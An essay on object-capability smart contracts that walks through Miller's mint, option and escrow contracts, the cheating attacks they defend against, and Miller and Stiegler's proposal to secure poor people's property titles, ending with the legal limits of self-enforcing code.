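The issuer runs a program called a mint for each currency. The mint creates purses, which are objects that each contain a balance, and anyone who holds two purses of the same currency can move money between them. Van Cutsem counts 25 lines of E in the original. This pseudocode follows the E version in *Two E language implementations*:

```
function makeMint():
    seal, unseal = makeSealerPair()

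    function makePurse(balance):
        require balance is a whole number, 0 or more

        function decr(amount):
            require amount is a whole number from 0 to balance
            balance = balance - amount

        purse =
            on getBalance:   return balance
            on sprout:       return makePurse(0)
            on getDecr:      return seal(decr)
            on deposit(amount, source):
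                unseal(source.getDecr())(amount)
                balance = balance + amount

        return purse

    return makePurse
```

The issuer calls `makeMint` once and gets back `makePurse`, which can create a purse containing any sum. Customers get only purses. A customer can check a purse's balance, deposit money into it from another purse, or use it to "sprout" an empty purse in the same currency.

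Each purse has its own `decr` function, short for "decrement", which takes money out of it. When Bob's purse receives a deposit from Alice's, it has to run the `decr` that belongs to Alice's purse. In a capability language, unlike many others, an object can't read the private data of another object of the same kind, so Alice's purse has to supply its `decr` on request. Bob's purse then has to check that the function is genuine. Otherwise Alice could write a fake purse whose `decr` did nothing, and the deposit would create $10 from nowhere.

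The sealer and unsealer do this check. The sealer puts something in a box that nobody can see into, and only the matching unsealer can open it. Each mint creates its own pair and keeps both halves private. If the unsealer opens a box, the contents must have come from a purse of the same mint.

Within one computer, this needs no encryption, although it sounds similar. A programmer who goes by dckc on GitHub transcribed the example into the language Kotlin and included the code for the sealer and unsealer, which depend on a private variable. To open a box, the unsealer empties the variable, tells the box to put its contents there, and then reads the variable. The sealer gives only genuine boxes access to the variable, so a fake box leaves it empty and the unsealer reports an invalid box.

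### A payment of $10

Say the issuer has created a purse of 100 for Alice and an empty one for Bob, and Alice wants to buy something from Bob for 10. Alice's program runs these lines:

```
payment = alicePurse.sprout()
payment.deposit(10, alicePurse)
bob.buy("book", payment)
```

Bob's program responds by running `bobPurse.deposit(10, payment)`, and it sends the book only if that succeeds. The balances change as follows:

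| Step | Alice's purse | Payment purse | Bob's purse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sprouts a payment purse | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice deposits 10 in it | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Alice sends it to Bob | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Bob deposits 10 from it | 90 | 0 | 10 |

In the last step, Bob's purse sends `getDecr` to the payment purse and receives a sealed box. It opens the box and runs the function inside with the amount 10. The function checks that the payment purse holds at least 10 and reduces that purse's balance to zero. Bob's purse adds 10 to its own balance only after this is done.

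After the deposit, Alice still has a reference to the payment purse, but the purse is empty. Bob has exclusive control of the money because it has moved to a purse that only he can reach. The deposit also confirms the payment's value, since it succeeds only if the payment purse is genuine, is in the right currency and contains enough. If Alice sends the same payment purse to both Bob and Carol, the first to deposit from it gets the money, while the other gets an error and keeps the goods.

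Bob could check the payment purse's balance instead, but a fake purse can return any number, and Alice could empty a real one a moment later.

Alice makes a separate payment purse because anyone who holds a purse can take everything in it. If she sent Bob her main purse, he could take all 100. For the same reason, she shouldn't deposit money from her main purse into an object Bob supplied. That object might not be a purse, and the `deposit` message would give it a reference to her main purse.

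### Three ways to cheat, and one that works

Suppose Alice sends Bob a forged purse that reports a balance of a million. When Bob's purse requests its `decr`, the forgery can't return a box that the mint's unsealer will open unless it got the box from a real purse, in which case the money comes out of that purse. If the box doesn't open, the program stops before adding to Bob's balance. A purse from another currency fails the same way, because each mint has its own sealer.

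If Alice tries to move 200 out of a purse containing 100, `decr` rejects the amount. The withdrawal has to come before the addition because otherwise Bob's purse would already contain the extra 200 when the withdrawal failed.

A less obvious trick is to deposit a negative amount. Say Alice has two empty purses, A and B, and runs `B.deposit(-50, A)`. Subtracting −50 from A would leave it with 50, and adding −50 to B would leave it with −50. The total would still be zero, but Alice could throw B away and spend the 50 in A. The rule that an amount must be between zero and the balance prevents this.

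The JavaScript version by Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh replaces the sealer with a private table that maps each purse in the currency to its `decr`. Bob's purse looks up the object that Alice sent, and the deposit fails if the object isn't in the table. JavaScript represents whole numbers exactly only up to about nine quadrillion, so this version also checks that the deposit won't push the receiving purse over that limit. It makes every check before it changes either balance.

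The issuer can still inflate the currency, because it holds `makePurse` and can call `makePurse(1000000)` at any time. *Two E language implementations* points out that an E programmer can see from a quick look at the code that only mints can change the amount of money in circulation, and that a mint can create only its own currency. The program therefore protects customers from each other, but they have to trust the issuer. They also depend on the issuer to exchange a unit for an actual dollar, a promise the program doesn't contain.

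### An option contract as an object

A call option gives its holder the right to buy something at a fixed price, called the strike price, until a deadline. The call is "covered" if the seller already has the thing being optioned. For example, Bob owns ten shares and, for $30, sells Alice the right to buy all ten for $500 any time before noon on Friday.

If the ten shares are worth $580 on Friday morning, Alice will buy them for $500 and come out $50 ahead after subtracting the $30 she paid for the option. If they are worth $450, she'll let the option lapse, and Bob will keep his shares and the $30. With a paper agreement, Bob might sell the shares to somebody else on Wednesday, and Alice would have to sue him. The program prevents this by taking the shares from Bob at the start.

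The mint can issue shares as well as money, since a unit can represent one share in a particular company. Bob puts his ten shares into a purse called `escrow`, which only the option program can reach. A second purse, `proceeds`, starts empty and will receive Alice's money. This sketch is simpler than a working contract:

```
function makeCoveredCall(escrow, proceeds, strike, deadline, clock):
    state = "open"

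    option = on exercise(payment):
        require state is "open" and clock.now() < deadline
        proceeds.deposit(strike, payment)
        state = "exercised"
        return escrow

    seller =
        on takeShares:
            require state is "open" and clock.now() >= deadline
            state = "expired"
            return escrow
        on takeMoney:
            require state is "exercised"
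            return proceeds

    return option, seller
```

Alice gets `option` and Bob gets `seller`. What each can do depends on the state of the contract:

| State | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Open, before noon on Friday | Pay $500 and take the ten shares, or wait | Wait |
| Open, after noon on Friday | Nothing | Take back the ten shares |
| Exercised | Nothing more | Collect the $500 |
| Expired | Nothing | Nothing more |

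When Alice exercises the option, the program tries to deposit $500 from her payment purse. If the purse is fake or contains only $400, the deposit fails, the state remains "open", and Alice can try again before the deadline. If the deposit succeeds, she receives the purse containing the shares. Bob can't block the sale at that point because he holds no reference to `escrow`.

Like the option in Miller, Morningstar and Frantz, the sketch involves five parties: Alice, Bob, the issuer of the money, the issuer of the shares, and whoever runs the option program. When they all use different computers, E automatically turns the messages between them into a cryptographic protocol. Distance complicates the logic, because Alice's payment might still be on its way to the money issuer at noon. A working version therefore needs another state, in which Bob has to wait until the issuer reports whether the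 payment succeeded.

If Alice wants to sell the option to Carol before Friday, she can send Carol the reference, but Alice would keep a copy and could exercise the option first. Having an issuer for options too solves this problem. Miller's ERights website describes an issuer that makes access to a particular object exclusively transferable, creating a right that is exclusive and exercisable but not fungible. Carol also needs to know what she is buying. In Agoric's *Covered Call Contract*, a later program of this kind, a prospective buyer can see what the holder would receive by exercising the option.

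### Swapping money for shares

In the $10 payment, Alice took a risk. Bob had her money before he sent the book, and he might never have sent it. Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh wrote a contract of 42 lines in JavaScript that removes this risk when both sides of the trade are electronic rights. In their example, Alice wants to exchange $10 for seven of Bob's shares. Each of them gives an escrow agent a purse containing what they are offering and an empty purse for what they want. The agent then runs the exchange:

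1. The agent creates a new purse at the money issuer and another at the stock issuer.
2. It tries to move Alice's $10 into one and Bob's seven shares into the other.
3. If both deposits succeed, it sends the money on to Bob and the shares to Alice.
4. If either deposit fails, or if Alice or Bob cancels before both have succeeded, it returns whatever it has collected.

Databases use a similar method, called two-phase commit, to make sure that several computers either all record a change or all discard it.

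Creating the new purses is the hard part, because the agent has no prior knowledge of either issuer. If it used Alice's money purse to make a new one, a fraudulent purse could produce a fake that reported every deposit as successful without moving any money, and Alice would get the shares for nothing. If it used Bob's purse, Bob could supply a fake that stole the $10. So the agent gets from each purse its function for making new purses, and continues only if both functions are the same object. In the JavaScript mint, all purses in a currency share one such function.

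When the answers differ, either somebody is lying or Alice and Bob have different currencies in mind, and the agent doesn't need to know which. Alice could write a fake purse that gives the genuine function, but the agent would then create a genuine purse, which would reject a deposit from her fake.

Cancellation creates another risk. The contract acts on whichever happens first: both deposits succeed, something fails, or one party cancels. Alice cancels by sending a signal, and in this system a signal can report either success or failure. If the contract used her signal unchanged, she could "cancel" with a success, which would let the exchange go ahead and might give her Bob's shares before her $10 was in escrow. A short function, `failOnly`, prevents this by turning any cancellation into a failure.

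They wanted non-experts to be able to write contracts that other non-experts could understand, and chose JavaScript partly because so many people know it. The cancellation trap makes that seem optimistic, since an amateur could probably follow the four steps above but might easily leave out `failOnly` and never notice.

### Whom each party has to trust

Alice and Bob don't trust each other in this example, but they both trust the money issuer with their money, the stock issuer with their shares, and the escrow agent with whatever they are exchanging. The agent and the two issuers don't need to trust anyone, including each other.

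Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh checked what happens if Alice or Bob cheats, assuming that the other three parties run the code honestly. They acknowledged that a full analysis should consider every combination of honest and dishonest parties. A dishonest agent could keep the $10 and the seven shares, but it couldn't take the rest of Alice's money because she followed the principle of least authority and gave it a purse containing only $10.

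An agent that specializes in simple swaps can't help people who have written an unusual contract. For them, the paper proposes a contract host, a computer that runs any contract its users agree on. Bob sends the host the contract's source code and receives a single-use token for each side. He gives one to Alice and tells her which contract it belongs to and which side she will take.

Alice has no reason to believe Bob. She sends the host the token, the source code she has read and the side she expects to play, and the host rejects her request if any of these doesn't match. Otherwise it holds her contribution until Bob's arrives and then starts the contract. The host runs the code in a closed environment that contains little except tools for handling delayed messages, so a malicious contract can't read the host's files. Alice and Bob still have to agree on the issuers, the code, who plays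 which side, and a host they both trust.

### Checking that the mint is safe

A short program is easier to check than a long one, but even a careful reader can miss something in the mint's code. *Two E language implementations* is nearly right in saying that only the holder of a purse can change its balance. Suppose Alice gives Bob access to her purse through a revocable forwarder, like the one Miller and Shapiro described. Bob calls `getDecr` and keeps the sealed box it returns. After Alice revokes his access, he builds a fake purse that returns the old box, then deposits from the fake purse into his own. The box still opens, so the deposit takes money from Alice's purse. It would have been safer to give Bob a payment purse with a small balance. The JavaScript mint doesn't have this weakness, because no box ever leaves the issuer and the forwarder isn't in the table of purses.

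Ordinary specifications tend to miss problems like this. They state what each operation does when used correctly, for instance that a deposit of 10 raises the balance by 10. Every such statement about `deposit` could remain true after a programmer added a new message that let anyone empty any purse. *Holistic Specifications for Robust Programs* (Drossopoulou et al., 2020) introduced specifications that instead state what must be true before an effect can occur. One such rule might be that a purse's balance can fall only if someone with access to that purse causes it. The whole program has to satisfy the rule, including any message that a programmer adds later.

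These specifications also allow for re-entrancy, which happens when outside code calls back into a program before the program has finished an operation. The E mint is exposed to this because Bob's purse sends `getDecr` to an object that Alice supplied, so her code runs in the middle of his deposit and could start another deposit immediately. She gains nothing, because the program hasn't changed either balance at that point. A program that credited Bob before sending `getDecr` would be much less safe.

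Several of the same researchers continued this work in *Necessity Specifications for Robustness* (2022). *Reasoning about External Calls* (2025) deals with trusted code that has to call unchecked code, as `deposit` does. All three papers cite the 2000 paper, whose 25-line program was still giving researchers something to work on 25 years later.

### A bank without immediate answers

In the classic mint, Bob's purse requests a `decr`, runs it and adds to its own balance in one uninterrupted step. This only works if each request gets an immediate response. If the two purses were on different continents, the delay would be unpredictable, and other messages could arrive in between. The JavaScript version waits until the payment reference resolves to an object, then does everything else in one step on the issuer's computer, so all the purses in a currency have to be on that computer.

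Many people who worked with capabilities took this as proof that a bank couldn't rely on delayed messages alone. In *The Pebble Bank*, Lemmer-Webber (2021) recalled using the example from the 2000 paper to explain to Jessica Tallon, then in her second week of full-time work on Spritely, why their system needed immediate calls. Tallon replied, "I don't think that's true", and described a bank that used only delayed messages.

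Tallon had been thinking about Sweden's plans for an electronic krona. Her design in Spritely Institute's *Digital cash in an asynchronous environment* aims to keep many of the qualities of cash while preventing people from printing money or spending it twice. It shows that immediate calls are convenient but not required. Programmers still seem to value the convenience, and the library for Spritely's Goblins system includes a version of the classic program, which Spritely Institute's *Simple Mint* presents as a standard example of capabilities.

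### What the computers have to guarantee

These programs assume that the language enforces the rules for capabilities, but standard JavaScript doesn't fully enforce them. Code that receives an object can often modify it. Someone with a reference to Bob's purse could replace its `deposit` function with one that always reports success, and Bob would send out goods without being paid. The mint prevents this by freezing each purse before releasing it.

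Miller's reasoning also doesn't carry over to typical languages for blockchain contracts. *Rich Specifications for Ethereum Smart Contract Verification* (2021) points out that a program in these languages can find a contract's address in many ways besides receiving it from someone who has it. Keeping a purse's address private is therefore not enough to protect it.

In the JavaScript design, a random string at the end of a web address serves the same purpose as E's Swiss number, so anyone who learns a purse's address can use the purse.

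The computers also have to keep their records intact through crashes and network faults. If the issuer's machine confirmed Bob's deposit, then crashed and restarted from an older copy of its records, the money would be back in Alice's payment purse after Bob had sent the book. If the network delivered Alice's first deposit twice, she would put $20 into the payment purse instead of $10. Miller, Van Cutsem and Tulloh planned to rely on Ken, a system that saves a program's state before sending any message that depends on it, and delivers each message exactly once and in order. Ken's JavaScript version did not yet exist when they published, and the existing Ken software did not encrypt its connections, so it couldn't guarantee who had sent a message.

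Ken also relies on every computer eventually restarting. The paper treats a crash as "a very long (possibly infinite) pause", which is a reasonable model for programmers but less acceptable to customers whose money is held up. If the escrow agent's machine breaks down permanently after collecting Alice's $10, nobody can get the money back, even though it wasn't stolen. Alice can't use her right to cancel because the agent's machine has to process the cancellation. Van Cutsem distinguishes failures of integrity, such as Bob stealing Alice's money, from failures of availability, such as Bob preventing her from spending it. Capabilities mainly address integrity.

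A programming language also can't stop whoever runs the issuer's machine from editing the balances in its memory, no matter how well the mint's code protects them from other programs. Agoric later ran contracts of this kind on a blockchain so that customers wouldn't have to trust the owner of any one machine.

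## Why did Mark Miller think such contracts could work without courts?

Miller's reason for thinking contracts could work without courts predates the mint and the option contract. In *Markets and Computation* (Miller and Drexler, 1988), he and Eric Drexler, an engineer better known for his ideas about nanotechnology, wrote that computers can impose rules as "genuine constraints", while human law can only penalize people who break its rules.

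Over the next fifteen years, Miller extended this idea from trade between programs to trade between people. He summed it up in the slogan "computer security is the future of law" and gave a talk in 1997 with almost the same title. In *towards digital and private common law* (2007), a post on his blog Unenumerated, Szabo wrote that the slogan captured the spirit of the subject "with perhaps some utopian exaggeration". Miller made his fullest argument in 2003, when he and Marc Stiegler, a programmer and novelist, applied the idea to the houses of the world's poor, a hard test because no program can hold a house.

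### Property rights inside a computer

The 1988 work grew out of a conversation about programming. In a 2019 interview that Agoric published, Miller recalled telling Drexler about encapsulation, the rule that one object can't read or change another's private data. Drexler replied that it sounded like the economist Friedrich Hayek's explanation of property rights. Hayek had argued that people make plans without knowing each other's, and that ownership keeps those plans from conflicting because owners know that nobody else will use what is theirs. Programmers who write parts of a system separately have the same problem, and encapsulation solves it in much the same way.

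Miller and Drexler wrote three papers on what would happen if software had actual property rights. They called their proposal "agoric", from the Greek word for a marketplace. Programs in an agoric system would buy processor time and memory from the machine's owner and charge each other for services.

One of Drexler and Miller's examples was the round-robin scheduler, which gives every running process an equal turn on the processor. If two programs each run one process, each gets half the time. But if one of them starts nine more processes, it gets ten turns out of eleven, and the other program can do nothing about it. A program that had to buy its turns would gain nothing by splitting itself into more processes. In *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988), they worked out how to auction processor time and how to run a market in storage. Objects in memory would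 pay rent, and the system would evict any that could not.

Eviction is easy here because the object exists only as long as the machine stores it. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) also applies this to theft, stating that programs in a market built on these rules "could no more steal than human entities can travel faster than light".

The same paper describes the problem that makes strangers want a court. Two dealers who will never deal with each other again agree to swap goods by leaving bags at separate places. Each reasons that leaving an empty bag is better whatever the other does, so both leave empty bags and get nothing. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which programs played a similar game against each other about 200 times in a row. The winner was TIT FOR TAT, which cooperated on the first move and then copied its opponent's last move. Repetition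 made honesty worthwhile without outside enforcement. Miller's later proposals relied on repetition in some places and on escrow in others.

*Markets and Computation* also describes two limits on the claim. First, security has to start at the bottom layer of the system, because any program below a secure language can ignore its rules and "wreak havoc". This limit applies to the mint as well. Second, as of 1988, no one had found a secure way to pay money between machines that distrusted each other without a trusted third machine acting as a bank. Miller and Drexler's market without police therefore still depended on honest people to run the machine and the bank.

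### AMIX

A company was already building a market of this kind for people. The American Information Exchange (AMIX) was an online service where users could sell each other information and consulting work. Morningstar, who had led AMIX's engineers, described it in *What Agoric Learned from the American Information Exchange About Online Markets* (2020) as possibly the first smart-contracting system. He wrote that it influenced Szabo's thinking before Szabo coined the term "smart contract".

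Morningstar explains it with the example of a commissioned blog post. The buyer agrees to pay $500, half in advance and half on delivery, and the post is due at the end of the month. When the two sides accept the terms, the system moves $250 to the writer's account. When the writer submits the work, the system checks the date and can release the other $250. It can't check whether the post is any good, or even on the right subject.

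AMIX left that question to people, and Morningstar says that much of the system dealt with what happens when things go wrong. The parties could agree in advance that an unhappy buyer would owe only part of the price, or that the writer would make a set number of revisions. They could also name a neutral third party. AMIX kept a record of the negotiation, the terms and the delivered work, and could send it to an arbitrator in a standard form. Miller and Stiegler later called this mix of automatic and human parts a "split contract".

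Information is also awkward to sell, because a buyer who reads a market report before paying no longer needs to buy it. AMIX therefore showed buyers a seller's record, including reviews from earlier customers and how often the seller's deals had ended in disputes.

AMIX did without courts mainly by using a cheaper judge. The program could enforce the price and the deadline, and an arbitrator decided the rest. This arrangement got little testing. The software company Autodesk invested in June 1988, and in *Understanding AMIX*, Walker (1989) was already reminding its managers why. Fourmilab's *American Information Exchange (AMIX), Split Contracts, Computational Law, and Decentralised Arbitration* (2021) records that Autodesk gave up AMIX in August 1992, after a pilot but before the planned official launch. Walker thought AMIX might have become what eBay later was. That is hard to judge from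 a pilot, and eBay's early trade was in physical goods, which AMIX did not handle.

### The argument of 2003

Miller and Stiegler, in *The digital path*, started from the work of the economist Hernando de Soto. In *The Mystery of Capital* (2000), de Soto estimated that people in poor countries owned $9.3 trillion worth of buildings without formal title, more than half the value of all the companies traded on US stock markets. Neighbours know who owns each house and wouldn't try to evict the owner. But a bank in another city can't lend against the house, because it has no reason to believe it could take possession if the owner stopped paying.

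Governments had tried to fix this before by sending surveyors, interviewing residents and setting up official registries, but they ignored the rules each village had worked out for itself. The villagers kept trading houses in their own way without updating the registry, which soon bore no relation to who owned what. De Soto did better by learning the local rules and fitting them into national law. In Peru, his organization helped 250,000 people formalize their property over four years, which brought the government $2.1 billion in new tax revenue. But the work was slow, and officials and lawyers with an interest in the old system fought it.

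Miller and Stiegler supported de Soto's reforms but thought there might be a faster way. Their argument runs roughly like this:

1. A house can secure a loan from a stranger only if the stranger can rely on the transfer of its title.
2. Poor countries lack widely trusted institutions to record and transfer titles, and such institutions take a long time to grow.
3. A program that holds the assets in escrow can carry out a deal between strangers and leave nothing for a court to enforce.
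4. A trusted host can run such a program without understanding it, so each village can keep its own rules.
5. Well-known institutions in rich countries could sell these services over the internet.
6. Poor people could therefore borrow against their houses without waiting for their governments to reform.

Miller and Stiegler gave the example of two villagers who don't know each other and trade a tractor through a title registry run by Citibank in New York. They suggested that people already trusted such institutions because of Western television, naming CNN, *Dallas* and *Baywatch*. This is one of the weaker parts of the argument, since viewers learn little from a show like *Baywatch* about which institutions keep honest records.

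The third premise is true of anything that exists only as an electronic record. Someone who abandons a contract partway through leaves behind whatever the program is holding. Miller and Stiegler chose escrow because it was simpler to explain and build, and it works for people who have no reputation yet. They didn't expect it to become the most common method, because it ties up capital and many online businesses already relied on reputation.

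### A contract as a board game

Miller and Stiegler compared a contract to a board game. When two people negotiate, they design a game that both are willing to play. Once they start, the program keeps track of the board and accepts only legal moves.

Their simplest game came out of work that Dean Tribble and Randy Farmer had done for AMIX. Alice has money, Bob has shares, and each can put something on the board as an offer:

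| State | On the board | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing | Bob offers shares (to B), or Alice offers money (to C) |
| B | Bob's shares | Bob takes them back (to A), or Alice offers money (to D) |
| C | Alice's money | Alice takes it back (to A), or Bob offers shares (to D) |
| D | Both | Either takes back their own piece (to B or C), or Bob takes the money (to E) |
| E | Bob's shares | Alice takes the shares (to F) |
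| F | Nothing | The game is over |

The parties can move back and forth among the first four states for as long as they like. Bob commits himself by taking Alice's money in state D. The board then looks as it did in state B, with only his shares on it, but now only Alice can pick them up. Bob can't take both the money and the shares, so Alice doesn't need to sue him for the shares.

A working program needs more detail than this. For instance, Alice might replace her $10 with $1 just before Bob's acceptance arrives, committing him to a bad price. Bob could prevent this by stating the amount he is accepting, so that the program would reject his move if the money on the board didn't match.

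The host that runs the game doesn't need to know what the pieces are worth or the reasons for the rules. Miller and Stiegler called this "oblivious escrow". It matters for the villages because a bank or government has to learn local rules before it can apply them, while a host only has to run the program. Few villagers would write their own programs. Miller and Stiegler expected most people to fill in the blanks in a ready-made contract, or perhaps to draw the rules as a diagram, which might help people who can't read.

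### Selling a seat in the game

A place in a contract that lasts for a while can itself be valuable. In the covered call, for instance, Alice's side of the board is worth money until the option expires. Miller and Stiegler pictured it as a chair she sits in to play. She can sell the chair because the host also acts as its issuer and moves access from her to the buyer.

If Fred wants to buy Alice's chair, they set up a second game on another host, where the pieces are Fred's money and the right to sit in Alice's chair. The first host then both runs the option game and acts as an issuer in the sale.

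Fred doesn't trust Alice's description of what he is buying, and the first host can't confirm it because the host doesn't understand the game either. But with Alice's permission, the host can show him the program, the current state of the board and the value of the pieces on it. Alice can then explain the rules, and he can check her explanation against the program. If the program is too hard for him, he can ask someone he trusts, as he might ask a lawyer about a paper contract.

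This step is supposed to turn a house into capital. The village's rules about who may live in a house, sell it or inherit it go into one program. The owner's seat in that program can then be used in a second contract, such as a mortgage. The lender puts up the loan, the borrower puts up the seat as collateral, and the contract tracks when payments are due. The borrower gets the seat back after making every payment, but the lender may take it if a payment is too late. The lender can also sell its own seat in the mortgage.

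The host may be able to ignore the village's customs, but Fred, the lender, can't, because the seat's value depends on the rules inside it. Miller and Stiegler admitted that he might reject an unusual contract because it would take too much effort to understand. They expected this to push villages gradually towards standard contracts after trade had begun, whereas a government has to standardize the rules before trade can start. That seems a real advantage. Still, lenders have to learn the local rules, and one making a $500 loan will not want to pay a specialist to read the program.

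### Who has to trust whom

The simple exchange has the same five parties as the earlier swap of money for shares, with the contract host in the escrow agent's place. The sale to Fred adds a second host. Trust runs mainly from the players to the institutions:

| Who | Has to trust | With what |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | The contract host | Everything on the board, and faithful running of the program |
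| Alice and Bob | The two issuers | Accurate records of the money and the shares |
| Alice and Bob | Their own computers | Every move they can make |
| Fred | The host of Alice's game | A true copy of the program and the board, and the transfer of her seat |
| The host and the issuers | None of the other parties | Nothing |

Alice and Bob could trade safely even if both used false names. The value of the host's reputation discourages it from running off with the money.

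Miller and Stiegler called trust in one's own computer "a dangerous assumption, but we cannot proceed without it". Anyone who takes over Alice's computer can make any move she could, and the host will accept it as hers. Courts sometimes let people undo what a fraudster did in their name, but in this game a completed move is final. The danger may well be greater for a borrower who has to use someone else's phone or needs a neighbour to read the screen.

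### From an electronic title to a real house

Changing the ownership record is enough to transfer shares or electronic money, but not a house. Suppose Sam borrows $2,000 against his home and stops paying. The program transfers the title to the bank, as agreed. If the village lets Sam stay, he has both the house and the $2,000, while the bank has only an entry in a database. The escrow works as designed but doesn't protect the bank, because it controls the title record and not the house.

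Like Szabo, Miller and Stiegler held that force can't be used over the internet, and they concluded that smart contracts can't make people honor what the contracts record. Governments can evict people, but de Soto had found that squatters often defeated governments too. Miller and Stiegler concluded that the village itself had to regard a transfer of property as legitimate, and they suggested two ways to achieve this.

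The first was to have a rating agency record how often each village had honoured transfers of title, much as a credit bureau records whether a person repays loans. If a village had honoured 90 percent of transfers, a lender might treat the title to a $5,000 house as worth about $4,500, less the cost of collecting. Miller and Stiegler preferred ratings to title insurance at the start because an insurer would need large reserves to cover possible claims.

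Ratings put the village in a repeated game, like the players in Axelrod's tournaments, because a village that refuses one transfer will find it harder to borrow later. But people within the village have different incentives. Sam's family gains a house by refusing to leave, while the lower rating hurts all the neighbours, who must decide whether cheaper loans in future are worth evicting people they know. A village that has never had a default also has no record to rate, so its first lenders would have to guess whether it would allow a transfer.

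The second idea, which Miller and Stiegler took from Szabo's *Video Contracts* (1998), was to record the agreement on video. Szabo argued that people often convey understanding and commitment better without writing. Miller and Stiegler imagined that Sam has died and someone phones his son Bob, telling him to leave the family home because of a loan Bob has never heard of. The caller offers cryptographic proof, but neither Bob nor his neighbours have any reason to believe it. Miller and Stiegler conceded that the incentive from ratings is "far too weak an answer" here. But if the bank can show the village a video of Sam explaining in his own words what he was giving up, the neighbours may accept that the debt is real.

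This is the most persuasive part of their answer, because it offers the village the kind of evidence it already uses. But it depends on people believing the video is real, and software can now make a convincing fake of someone speaking. Miller and Stiegler suggested having a digital notary timestamp the recording, which would show that it existed before the dispute began but not that Sam was actually in it. Even a genuine video can't show that the house was Sam's alone to pledge. They proposed storing a chain of videos, starting with an interview when the title was first recorded, which might reveal a brother's claim if someone thought to interview him.

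Even if the whole village believes the video, someone still has to make Bob leave. Miller and Stiegler wrote that Bob's community probably has the power to evict him if enough people agree. Stiegler later returned to the subject in a session summarized in Foresight Institute's *Marc Stiegler*. According to the discussion notes, social pressure includes permission to use physical force, so fully upholding local property rights would require some way to exert force locally. The arrangement therefore avoids the state's courts by relying on the village to hear the evidence, reach a judgment and carry it out. That may be quicker and fairer than a corrupt court, or it may be worse for a widow whose neighbours dislike her.

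### Hosts in several countries

Moving the records abroad creates another danger. If a village's titles were all held by a bank in New York, the US government could order the bank to freeze them, and the villagers would have even less influence over it than over their own government. Miller and Stiegler's main answer was competition among many hosts in different countries, because business would leave any country whose government began to interfere.

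They also proposed that a contract could run on seven hosts in different jurisdictions instead of one, and that an outcome would count only if five hosts voted for it. The issuers would have to refuse any transfer without five hosts' votes, and each issuer could itself be a group of institutions that voted in the same way.

If each host announces a single answer, one government would have to control five of the seven to force a false result. Controlling three would be enough to block any result, since only four honest hosts would be left. If each host independently has a 10 percent chance of going bad, the chance that at least five do is about 1 in 5,700, and the chance that at least three do is about 2.6 percent. So voting protects very well against theft and somewhat less well against delay. These figures would not hold if all seven hosts used the same flawed software or their governments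 agreed to act together, because the failures would no longer be independent.

A vote by the seven foreign hosts also protects only the record, and the village's own government can still send bulldozers regardless of the result. Miller and Stiegler acknowledged that the companies offering such services remained subject to the governments where they were based. By 2019, Miller had an example. The 2003 chapter assumed instant payment of the kind offered by e-gold, an electronic currency backed by gold, and thanked e-gold's founder, Doug Jackson. In the Agoric interview, Miller recalled that Jackson was later arrested and that this had a chilling effect on the work.

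### The claim about the rule of law

Miller and Stiegler ended by describing their system as a pure form of an old liberal ideal, "the rule of law and not of men". Courts apply general rules, but the judges who must interpret them may be biased or incompetent. A smart contract executes its rules automatically, "subject only to the honesty, not the judgment or skill" of competing hosts.

This is a fair description of the exchange between Alice and Bob, where the program has all the information that matters. It fits the mortgage on Sam's house much less well, because the rating agency has to judge whether the village honoured earlier transfers, the neighbours have to judge whether Sam understood the loan, and in a split contract an arbiter has to judge any dispute over the written terms. Szabo was more guarded in the Unenumerated post. He liked that code replaces the threat of violence and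 the corruptibility of human judgment, but added that it also removes human flexibility, and described its operation as "at times naive, adhesive, strict, and harsh".

### What came of the proposals

The vote among hosts came closest to happening as Miller and Stiegler had described it. It took a form neither of them foresaw in 2003, the blockchain, whose computers have to agree on each result. Miller said in the 2019 interview that he hadn't understood when Szabo tried to explain the power of this to him in the 1990s. He had been thinking about many separate hosts that competed for customers, while Szabo was thinking about how to make one institution more trustworthy than any of its members. Miller only saw the point once Bitcoin and Ethereum existed. He came to think of a blockchain as a computer built "out of agreement" instead of hardware, and as one possible host among many. He still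 believed that most contracts are local and don't need a blockchain.

Agoric's software also kept the tradeable seat. It treats the right to keep taking part in a contract as an electronic right, so one contract can handle rights created by another.

Miller and Stiegler had predicted that poor countries would adopt smart contracts first, as some had done with mobile phones. Miller remembered seeing mobile phones everywhere in Prague in 1998, when they were less common in Silicon Valley, and he put this down to the lack of a working telephone network. In 2019, however, he said that smart contracts had not entered the mainstream economy at all and were still too hard and too dangerous to write. The Foresight Institute's notes credit Stiegler with being the first to put the idea of recording village titles on video into practice, "at least as a thought experiment", in a series of science fiction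 novels. In these, communities in Benin record their property rights with a phone, settle most disputes through social pressure and send the rest to a mediator on a floating city.

A phone is easier to adopt than a land registry because it works as soon as the person at the other end has one too. A registry works only if the people around the house act on what it records. Keeping the registry on a blockchain can stop an official from secretly changing an entry, which is useful where officials take bribes. But it doesn't ensure that the first entry was correct. If a surveyor records the wrong brother as the owner, the blockchain will preserve the mistake, and the right brother will need somebody with the authority to change it.

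## What does contract law do that a program cannot?

In an undated essay, *Rights, Remedies, and Security Models*, Szabo wrote that self-enforcing mechanisms are far more efficient than legal remedies when they work, and far less dangerous to society, but that they cover a far narrower range of conflicts. Legal remedies, such as eviction or an award of damages, are dangerous because they depend on force, whereas a program can work without threats. When a program doesn't cover a conflict, people fall back on reputation, on an administrator who can cut off access, or on the courts.

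Legal scholars began to examine how narrow that range is after blockchains made smart contracts practical. Most of their objections apply even to a simple sale. Say Alice is opening a café. She orders forty chairs from Bob for $4,000 and puts the money in escrow. The program pays Bob if the carrier reports by 1 June that the chairs have reached the café. Otherwise it refunds Alice on 2 June.

### Events that nobody foresaw

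On 31 May a water main bursts and floods the street. Bob's driver can't get through until 3 June. By then Alice has her refund, so she ends up with both the chairs and the $4,000. The delay did her no harm, since customers couldn't have reached the café either, and a judge would probably make her pay. The law supplies default rules where a contract is silent, while a program can only do whatever its code happens to do in that situation.

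Bob could ask for a flood clause next time, but he'd also want clauses for strikes, fires and a carrier that goes bankrupt. Ten events that may or may not happen can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways, and someone has to check that the program handles each one sensibly. Arruñada (2017) makes this point about all but extremely simple transactions in *Blockchain's Struggle to Deliver Impersonal Exchange*. Lawyers avoid the problem with loose standards, such as a duty to deliver "within a reasonable time", which can cover a flood that neither side thought of.

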